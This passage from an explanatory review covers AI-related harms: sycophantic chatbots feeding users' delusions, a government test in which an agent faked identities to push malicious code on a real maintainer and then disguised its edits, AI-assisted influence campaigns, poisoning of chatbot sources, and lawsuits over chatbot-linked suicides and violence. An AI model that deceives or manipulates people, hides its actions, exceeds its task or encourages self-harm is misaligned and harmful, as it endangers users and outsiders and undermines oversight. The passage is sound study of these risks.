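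This is the evidence from ordinary use that most closely matches the theory. Earlier evidence that raters reward such behaviour came from simulated users or experiment participants. Here, real users of a commercial product, often talking about their own lives, gave higher ratings to conversations that could mislead them. OpenAI had used the same kind of rating as a reward.

Even so, the result does not show that training caused Claude's behaviour. The comparison is between different conversations held by different people. Somebody who confides in a chatbot about a divorce may give a thumbs-up more readily than somebody whose code won't run, whatever the chatbot says. The same pattern held within each subject area, which makes this explanation less likely, but people who discuss the same subject still differ. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply. Also,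 most people never rate a conversation, and those who do may not be typical.

Claude could also have learned the habit elsewhere. It was trained to continue human writing, which contains many examples of friends taking each other's side, and many of these users asked outright for agreement.

The researchers did test one step by which ratings might shape a model's behaviour. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to select the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large samples. If the preference model favoured disempowering replies, as users appear to, the share of them among the selected replies should have risen as the samples grew. The share hardly changed.

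This result counts against the simplest explanation, in which users reward the behaviour, the preference model learns to score it highly, and training on those scores makes the chatbot do it more. But it is not very reassuring, because the preference model did not discourage the behaviour. The test covered only one preference model and used artificial requests, and the model that classified the replies sometimes gave near-identical ones different labels. Picking the best of 32 answers is also a fairly weak form of optimisation compared with full reinforcement learning.

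The trend in the ratings is just as hard to interpret. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know why. The new models may have behaved differently, but a change caused only by new models should have appeared at once, and the rise took several months. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models made fewer basic mistakes, people may have rated fewer conversations containing them, which would have made personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

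### Nineteen people with delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) traces how a person gets from an idle question to a fixed false belief, a process that statistics on millions of conversations reveal little about. It uses the complete logs of 19 people, which contain 391,562 messages. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

The people in this study, or in some cases their families, reported that a chatbot had caused them psychological harm. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such people, and journalists referred some others. The researchers also excluded any log that showed no sign of delusion. The study therefore cannot show how common such cases are. It also has no comparison group of people who chatted as much and stayed well, so it cannot show which of the chatbot's behaviors are dangerous and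 which are merely common.

About half of the logs involved new scientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the idea that the AI was sentient. One person started by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Several people developed rituals, such as pasting a special message into each new chat to bring back "their" chatbot.

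The researchers had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, check every message against descriptions of 28 behaviours. In 37.5 percent of its messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, in one case by suggesting that an idea was worth billions of dollars. In 21.2 percent, it claimed or implied that it was sentient. Moore and colleagues report that more than 70 percent of its messages were sycophantic in one part of their paper, and more than 80 percent in another. Both figures probably overstate the flattery, because the researchers counted summaries of what the user had just said as sycophancy, and good listeners also summarise.

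The user and the chatbot encouraged each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also continued for more than twice as many messages as usual after either side expressed romantic interest. A company that rewarded long conversations might therefore reward declarations of love. But the causation could run the other way, because someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot will talk to it for longer anyway.

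The chatbots were unreliable in a crisis. The researchers checked by hand all 69 messages they counted as expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9 percent. After the 82 messages that expressed violent thoughts, they discouraged violence in only 16.7 percent of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged violence, 33 percent and 17 percent. The lower figure may be an error, since it matches the figure for discouragement. Similar conversations have featured in lawsuits over users' deaths.

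Gemini's labels agreed with the majority of human annotators 77.9 percent of the time, but agreement was far worse for some behaviours and barely better than chance on whether the chatbot had exaggerated its own abilities. The broad pattern, in which the user looks for confirmation, gets it and builds on it, is more trustworthy than any single percentage. It resembles what Sharma and colleagues found in Claude. The two studies used different chatbots and selected conversations very differently, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to GPT-4o.

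### An agent that tried to trick a maintainer

In all these cases, the chatbot was talking to the person whose approval or attention mattered. A test in July 2026 showed that a model may also try to deceive people who have no part in scoring it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well agents could attack computer networks. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data in a simulated network.

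AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the volunteers who maintain the project, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

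Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. A model rewarded for passing tests can gain from manipulating people only when someone stands between it and its goal. This agent had access to the internet, where it found such a person and treated getting past him as part of its task.

The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear to have no solution within the rules. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the agent sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

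### What a log leaves out

The agent's log includes its written reasoning, but this may not settle what it intended. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the test in simulation and found that the model's reasoning often described its targets as simulated too. If the model believed this, it was not trying to deceive a real person. But its arguments for the belief were invalid, and it frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies. It advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

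Most chatbot logs don't include the model's reasoning. When GPT-4o told a user that it loved them, it might have been playing along with a story, imitating romances in its training data, or repeating something that had earned approval before. The words would be the same in each case, so to identify the cause, researchers need to know what the company rewarded and how the model behaved before and after. OpenAI's two short accounts are therefore more informative about causes than hundreds of thousands of messages.

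Logs also don't show what happens after a conversation ends. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell whether a person who sent her sister a furious message made up with her a week later. Moore and colleagues knew more, because journalists had confirmed some of the events and a related project interviewed many of the same people. But they had no diagnoses and no systematic record of how anyone's health changed.

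Logs also don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. People incorporated technology into their delusions long before AI existed. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 description of patients who believed an "influencing machine" controlled them. Some of the 19 people might have become ill anyway and found confirmation elsewhere. Chatbots can also help. The same paper mentions a randomised trial in which people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than on a waiting list.

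Only a comparison can separate these possibilities, and companies already routinely make the right kind of comparison. OpenAI and Meta both gave new versions to some users and not to others, but they mainly measured whether people liked the new version or used it more. They could also apply Sharma and colleagues' ratings to both groups' conversations. At the rate found in Claude, 100,000 conversations with the old version would include about 48 with signs of a distorted view of reality. If a new version raised the rate by half, there would be about 72. That difference is just large enough to distinguish from chance, provided that each conversation comes from a different person. A seven-day trial would still miss delusions that take months to develop.

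## Influence campaigns that use generative models

The chatbots in those logs influenced their own users. Governments, companies and political groups also use generative models to influence people who may never use a chatbot, through posts, articles and messages that hide who is behind them. This is instructed manipulation, because the organisers choose the message and the model helps them produce or deliver it. Some extremists also recruit this way, as the next section describes.

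Much of the evidence comes from AI companies, because they can see what a campaign's staff ask their models to do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes four influence operations, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine. Both companies banned the accounts they linked to these operations. But they can report only the operations they noticed. Once the material leaves their service, they rely largely on public posts and other people's research to find out what happened to it.

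### What a model changes

The most obvious change is that each message costs less to produce. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that used a single Claude account to write for them. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Their politics depended on who was paying, and the agency sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. In Bangladesh, one person ran a program that had Claude invent news in fixed batches. It produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories that favoured the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024.

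Lower costs also bring in new suppliers. C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea, says in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI has made it possible for many more firms to sell influence campaigns.

Models can also keep up a false identity in conversation, which lets them answer a person's doubts in a way that a fake news site can't. In one of Anthropic's cases, people linked to the MEK, an Iranian opposition group in exile, had a Claude-based agent read about 8,400 posts by a real activist and copy his style. The agent then discussed politics with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

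Influence campaigns also use generative models for ordinary administration. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write employment contracts that required a radio station's staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia. Claude also wrote the criteria for scoring the staff's articles. The operators scored the articles themselves, then asked Claude to recommend whom to keep and whom to dismiss.

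Company reports seldom compare a campaign before and after it started using a model. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for DCWeekly.org, a Russian-backed site that BBC journalists and Clemson University researchers had exposed in December 2023. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the study covered nearly 23,000 articles. The site's output doubled after it adopted AI tools, and its articles remained as persuasive as before.

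This is some of the best evidence that a model helps a real propaganda outlet, though a comparison over time cannot rule out other changes, such as a bigger budget. The site's influence also did not necessarily double. That would require people to read twice as many of its articles, and the extra articles may have competed with the old ones for the same readers.

### What the campaigns are gaming

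Replies and shares push a post up a feed, but they are better evidence of interest when they come from people acting independently. If one agency controls 250 accounts that share an article, a ranking rule that counts each account separately will count one opinion 250 times. The French agency used more than 250 accounts it controlled to comment on its material, and it designed its articles to raise its sites' search rankings.

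A platform that Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul sold fake engagement. It managed about a thousand fake accounts on X, mainly to influence politics in Malaysia. Its dashboard had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for one million views for the Malaysian prime minister's account. The dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official, but Anthropic could not verify the figures, and a company that sells fake engagement has a reason to inflate them.

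A model can help choose how fake accounts engage with posts, as well as write their text. Anthropic (2025) found a commercial service that used Claude to decide when its fake accounts should like, share or comment on real people's posts.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and posted complaints that data centres were raising household electricity bills. One of their reports analysed how Facebook recommends posts and detects fake accounts. OpenAI has a stake in this subject because it depends on data centres and a related network had attacked the company. It acknowledges, however, that the campaign exploited concerns many Americans already had.

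Influence campaigns can also game moderation rules. A platform may treat a large number of complaints about an account as a sign that its owner has broken the rules. In February, OpenAI reported that a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had described filing thousands of complaints against a dissident on X. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted the dissident's account, but could not confirm that the complaints were the reason.

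In all these cases, people do the gaming and the model is only their tool. If the model refused to help, the ranking or moderation rule would still reward anyone who produced the signals some other way.

### How far the material travels

Both companies rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far material spreads. It runs from 1, for material confined to one community on one platform, to 6. A campaign reaches category 4 when mainstream media carry its material. The table lists some of the 2026 cases.

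| Campaign | Output | Reach | Category | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-origin criticism of US tariffs and technology policy | Short comments and cartoons | Little or no visible engagement on X | 1 | OpenAI |
| Praise for a Kenyan minister | Batches of 50 posts | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | 1 | Anthropic |
| French agency's fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles | Mostly its own sites and accounts | 2 | Anthropic |
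| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | Several platforms, but no sign of reaching real communities | 2 | Anthropic |
| Invented news in Bangladesh | At least 300 stories | Videos on several channels across three platforms | 3 | Anthropic |
| Rybar, a Russian network | Posts and comments in several languages | Many accounts with tens of thousands of followers | 3 (top end) | OpenAI |
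| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Articles and comments | Regional news sites, but few reactions on Facebook | 4 (low end) | OpenAI |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Daily scripts and posts | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | 4 | Anthropic |

These ratings measure exposure, so even a high one does not show that anyone changed their mind. A campaign with a low rating might still have succeeded if it had not been stopped early. Anthropic says it stopped the French agency before the agency could build a real audience.

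In the Rybar case, an operator used one prompt to generate seven posts for X, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. The most-viewed post got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The same model wrote both posts at the same time for the same purpose, so the difference probably came mainly from the accounts' existing audiences.

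The user linked to Chinese law enforcement recorded similarly poor results. By this person's count, one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3 percent, had received over 300 shares or comments.

The same user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching posts that its models had not written. The campaign's videos on one YouTube channel had at most four views each, and most of its posts on X had no engagement.

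View counts are a poor measure of harm when a campaign targets one person, because it can succeed without persuading any of the public. In the reports, the user also described flooding dissidents with abuse, harassing their families, and spreading a false announcement that one dissident had died. The user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up. OpenAI could not verify every claim, but it found traces of several of these campaigns, including the false death notice.

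### Borrowing an audience

Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI let campaigns produce more material and translate it better, but did not solve their main problem of reaching people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024). Several campaigns have since tried to solve it by using the audience or reputation of a newspaper, a research institute or a broadcaster.

One Russian operation placed commentary on African news sites under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with this byline but no credible evidence that he exists. The operation's most popular Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers, so the news sites probably gave it far more exposure than it could have got by itself.

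OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more elaborate front, the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from other publications, some with the wrong people credited. The institute also published an index of national "sovereignty" that made Russia look good. The operation used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site. Most of these posts got few views, although Telegram channels connected with the operation had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each.

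The most successful front in these reports operated in Latin America. OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, calls the operation "Dark Clark". Russian operatives appear to have used an invented identity to run a research organisation called the Social Research Center (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). It recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and much of what it published was their original research. The operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, but also seems to have tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

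OpenAI put the Dark Clark operation in category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The report also covers an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists.

The category 5 rating applies to the whole operation, and ChatGPT's part in it seems to have been modest. The operatives used it to create fake leaked documents, but mostly to write internal reports for an unknown superior. They also said that news outlets had picked up their false stories. That claim needs outside confirmation, because they had a reason to exaggerate their success to their superior.

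The staff of some campaigns may be gaming a target. In the Argentine case, written instructions required every fake account to post 20 times a day and asked for daily progress updates. OpenAI thought the operation seemed designed to create the appearance of engagement rather than to attract any. If employers pay for posts because they cannot measure persuasion, a model that makes posts easy to produce will help staff meet the target even if nobody reads them.

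Anthropic found that material had the widest genuine reach where state media distributed it. People connected with the Russian outlets Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT used Claude to translate, rewrite and caption news, and in at least one case Claude's text went out on air. Claude saved these outlets work, but they would have had their audience without it.

### GoLaxy and the market for influence

A campaign that cannot reach a mass audience could instead pick out the people most worth influencing. Leaked papers published in the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *The GoLaxy Documents* suggest that the Chinese company GoLaxy offers this service. The papers run to 399 pages, according to The Record.

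GoLaxy says publicly that it gathers data and analyses public opinion. In the documents, it claims that it can reshape opinion for the Chinese government with what it calls the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, according to a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Lawfare describes a system that collects millions of pieces of data a day, builds psychological profiles of individuals and generates lasting false personas. The documents connect it with campaigns around the 2020 protests in Hong Kong and Taiwan's 2024 election. In 2020, the company reportedly tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts (AI Incident Database's *GoLaxy GoPro*).

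The number of accounts tracked measures how much data GoLaxy collected, not how many people it influenced. The claims about reshaping opinion come from the company's descriptions of its own product. Brett Benson, one of the two Vanderbilt researchers who revealed the documents, told The Record that he was "very skeptical" when he first saw them. Detailed profiles also may not make messages much more persuasive, since tailoring added only 0.4 points on average in the *Science* experiment. But profiles could still help a government find and intimidate its critics.

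A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, and the documents suggest it has worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies. However, Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control. Formal control may not matter much, because the German Marshall Fund (2026) describes for-profit firms as an established part of China's system of censorship, surveillance and propaganda. Buying influence from a contractor also lets a client deny involvement. For example, Anthropic never established who had commissioned the French agency's articles.

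### Writing for chatbots to read

Since many people now get information from chatbots, a campaign can also try to influence what the chatbots tell them. Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for publishing material so that large language models will absorb or retrieve it. The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of Moscow-based websites that publish pro-Kremlin claims. Nukta quotes an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read the sites directly, and The Decoder reports that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

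*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) describes how NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims 33 percent of the time.

That figure applies to questions about 15 stories chosen because the network had promoted them, so the rate for ordinary news questions should be much lower. Sadeghi and Blachez also write that the network's millions of articles "are now incorporated" in the output of Western AI systems, but the number of articles published cannot show how many any chatbot used.

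The network may not have caused every error, either. Lawfare distinguishes deliberate grooming from cases where chatbots pick up a false story by accident because it has spread so widely through fringe websites. Both are most likely on subjects where a search finds few reliable sources, which researchers call data voids. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study of how chatbots present Russian state media to their users, cites earlier findings that hostile states may be targeting these voids.

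If a chatbot finds a false claim through a web search, its developer can exclude the source or teach the chatbot to say that reliable information is scarce. Removing the claim is harder if the model learned it in training. In both cases, the campaign exploits a proxy by placing a claim on many websites in the hope that software will treat repetition as a sign of truth.

### Grok and South Africa

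Anyone who can change a chatbot's instructions can influence its answers without building any websites. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes an exchange in which a baseball podcast asked Grok for a player's statistics. Grok supplied them, then wrote at length about attacks on white farmers.

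Grok's maker, xAI, said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The company said the change, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, violated its policies and values. It also said the change had bypassed its review process for prompt edits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI reversed the change and promised extra checks and round-the-clock monitoring. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could examine them, IT-Online reports.

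This explanation shows that the behaviour came from an instruction rather than from training, but not who gave the instruction or why. Grok told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to discuss the subject, according to SpaceDaily. A chatbot can often repeat its prompt, but its output can't establish who wrote the prompt or whether they had permission. Elon Musk, xAI's owner, had previously accused South African leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", according to the same article. That explains why many people suspected him, but it isn't evidence that he ordered the change. This was also the second such incident in a few months. xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for one in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

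The episode shows that giving a political message to an existing audience takes little work. One edit affected Grok's replies across X within hours, whereas the French agency used 70 websites and hundreds of fake accounts and reached almost nobody. But the edit was so clumsy that users noticed it the same day. A subtler instruction could have lasted longer, though it would have had fewer chances to influence replies, as in the eight-week experiment on basic income. Publishing system prompts helps outsiders catch this kind of change if the published version is the one in use. It would not reveal a political slant a company introduced through training.

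### Swarms of personas, and the sceptics

So far, most campaigns have used models to do familiar work faster. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) predict a larger change once campaigns combine language models with autonomous agents. They expect groups of AI personas to enter many separate communities, adapt to how people there talk, and promote the same ideas in all of them.

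The result would be "synthetic consensus", their term for a false impression that many ordinary people agree. This could mislead people even if each message were unpersuasive, because people often treat widespread agreement as evidence. That is reasonable when others have formed their opinions independently. Newton, who reported on the paper for The Debrief, quotes its warning that this independence "collapses" when one operator can speak through thousands of fake identities. Schroeder and colleagues recommend intervening at several points and favour practical mechanisms over voluntary commitments by companies.

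The paper is a forecast, so it doesn't measure how well such a swarm would work. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) think that people have overestimated the influence of generative AI on elections. They reviewed the evidence from 2024 and concluded that the predicted large effects had not happened, and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more. They think demand and attention limit misinformation more than supply does, so producing more false stories will change little if people already come across more than they have time or inclination to read.

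*Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) agrees that AI did not cause the catastrophe in 2024 that some had feared, but warns against mistaking this for stability. Models have improved greatly since then, and we can infer little from the 2024 elections about agents that can keep up hundreds of conversations.

The more recent company reports, from 2026, mostly support Simon and Altay. Hundreds or thousands of fake accounts posted fluent text in many languages but usually attracted little attention from real people. The DCWeekly study also fits Simon and Altay's argument, since it found that a model increased supply but did not show that readership grew.

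But the argument about demand applies better to articles than to false consensus. Someone who never looks for propaganda may still read the comments in a local group and conclude that most of the neighbours oppose a new housing scheme. The personas would still have to get into the group and avoid detection, but the campaign would not depend on anyone wanting misinformation. The MEK operation comes closest to the forecast, because its members shared an AI agent that had long-term memory and talked with real people under a false identity. It was still far from influencing a whole society, as it sent one invented headline to just over 30 contacts.

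The evidence is also incomplete because OpenAI and Anthropic cannot see what people do with models that run on users' own computers. The Chinese law-enforcement user described running open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen this way, and OpenAI learned about it only because the same person asked ChatGPT to edit the reports. The companies' records might therefore miss successful swarms as well as many failed ones. Social networks are better placed to find out whether swarms work, because they know when they removed a network of fake accounts and could check whether opinions in the affected groups changed afterwards.

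## Incitement to violence and self-harm: case reports

Incitement urges people to act, whereas most influence campaigns try to change what people think. Generative models can contribute to incitement in three ways. Over weeks of private conversation, a chatbot may encourage its user toward violence or self-harm. A chatbot with a public account may post inflammatory material to thousands of strangers. People who already want violence may use a model to write, translate or illustrate their appeals for it.

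In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that the government may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is directed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. This test is hard to apply to a chatbot because it depends on the speaker's intent, which a language model may not have. It requires the lawless action to be imminent, but the conversations in these cases often went on for months. Suicide is also generally not a crime in the United States, so encouraging it is not incitement to lawless action.

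Families have therefore mostly sued AI companies for selling a defective product. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), for example, the parents' claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. The Superior Court of California in San Francisco gave a group of similar suits the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

### A crossbow at Windsor Castle

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to "Sarai", a companion he had created on the app Replika.

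Chail's case has a firmer record than any other, because he pleaded guilty and the judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence. The judge's sentencing remarks in *R v Chail* (Hilliard, 2023) give dates for many of the messages.

| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Chail forms a plan to kill the Queen, mainly as revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919 |
| 9 November | He buys the crossbow |
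| 2 December | He joins Replika |
| 5 December | He tells Sarai he is an assassin and asks if it still loves him |
| 11 December | He says he will probably die, and Sarai replies that his purpose is to live |
| 22 December | He asks about going after his target early, and Sarai reassures him that this would be all right |
| 24 December | He says he will die the next day. Sarai says it would never let that happen, but agrees that they will be united in death |

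The chatbot may have strengthened Chail's resolve, but it cannot have given him the idea, since he had the plan months before he joined the app and the weapon three weeks before. One psychiatrist thought his loneliness, depression and suicidal feelings made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. The prosecution's psychiatrist disagreed that Chail was psychotic, but also thought the chatbot's supportive replies might have reinforced his intentions.

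The chatbot may also have helped to stop him. Chail told the police that he gave himself up because he remembered Sarai telling him that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted this. Read on their own, the messages of 22 December would make Sarai look like an accomplice and those of 11 December like a good friend, but both could come from a system that affirms its user without keeping track of what he is planning.

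Sarai also suggested romantic role play a week after Chail joined. When he later asked whether its love was only programming, it called itself a robot "through and through", but the next day it told him that their love was real. Chail told a psychiatrist that being united with Sarai after death was a considerable motive. Replika's maker was not a party to the case, and Hilliard made no finding about how the company had trained the app. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital, and a further five years on licence.

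### The killing in Greenwich

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, lived with his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut. Police said he beat and strangled her in August 2025 and then killed himself, according to AP's *Open AI, Microsoft face lawsuit over ChatGPT’s alleged role in Connecticut murder-suicide* (2025). Soelberg had posted hours of video of his conversations with ChatGPT, in which it agreed that people were conspiring against him and told him he was not mentally ill. In these public excerpts, he and ChatGPT do not discuss killing his mother or himself.

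Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's delusions and helped direct them at his mother. It also alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, overrode safety objections to rush out the 2024 model, and that Microsoft approved the release despite knowing that safety testing had been cut short. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the claims. Fortune (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI has declined to give the estate the full chat history.

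The missing chats matter because the public ones support only part of the allegation. The public chats show a chatbot confirming a man's delusions, as in many of the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, but they do not establish whether it ever encouraged him to attack someone. A chatbot could also contribute to a killing without inciting it in the ordinary sense, by persuading a frightened man that his mother was an enemy.

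Soelberg's estate filed a second suit, in federal court, about his suicide. OpenAI wanted that case to wait for the state proceedings, but Judge Richard Seeborg let it continue in April 2026, Daily Journal (2026) reports. He doubted that the state case, which concerns a killing, would settle every issue in the suicide case. He did not rule on ChatGPT's part in either death.

### Adam Raine and the suits against OpenAI

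Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, helped him plan his death and gave him detailed instructions in his final hours. Their lawyers summarise these claims in Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025).

The parents say that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length above safety, Fortune (2025) reports. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also say that OpenAI had the technology to end such conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material.

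OpenAI told the court in November 2025 that Adam's death resulted from his misuse of ChatGPT. It said he had broken its terms of use and had had suicidal thoughts for years before, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also objected that the parents had quoted the chats selectively, and gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Metz reported for Bloomberg.

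Both accounts of the messages could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give harmful help, so the number of referrals is weak evidence that it was safe. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. If that happened here, the safety training lost its effect, which is a serious failure but different from a reward for engagement teaching the model to keep a suicidal boy talking. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew can't explain the messages, because Adam died about two weeks before its launch. Only internal records of what OpenAI rewarded, and why it chose not to end such conversations, could support the parents' claim about motive.

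More suits have followed. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 of them and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from late 2026, describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible. Other developers face similar claims. The law firm Edelson (2026) says that in March it filed the first wrongful-death suit over Google's Gemini, on behalf of the father of a 36-year-old man in Florida.

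Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the states coordinated their suits, use the same lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages. The eight complaints are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to eight.

### Character.AI

The first well-known American lawsuit concerned Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character based on one from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and had urged him in their last exchange to "come home" to it.

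Two Texas families sued in December 2024. One alleged that when a 17-year-old complained about his parents' limits on screen time, a character expressed sympathy with children who kill their parents. This is closer to incitement to violence than anything in the public part of the Soelberg chats, although the family did not claim that the teenager tried to kill anyone.

Character.AI said that it took safety seriously and had added protections for teenagers. In court, it argued that the US constitution protected its chatbots' output as free speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the output as speech. The ruling was important because a successful free speech argument might have ended many of these suits before anyone examined the company's product.

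No jury will test Garcia's account, because Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy that October, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Bankruptcy normally halts private suits against a company, so the public may never learn how Character.AI trained its characters or whether it rewarded them for holding teenagers' attention.

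### When everyone can read the reply

On 8 July 2025, less than two months after its posts about South Africa, Grok began publishing antisemitic replies on X. It praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind hatred of white people. When users asked, it also described how to break into a political commentator's home and assault him. Unlike replies in a private chat, these appeared in public threads where anyone could read and repost them.

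xAI apologised four days later and published an explanation. It said that a software update, active for 16 hours, had brought old instructions back into use. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in some cases in order to engage the user, and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread.

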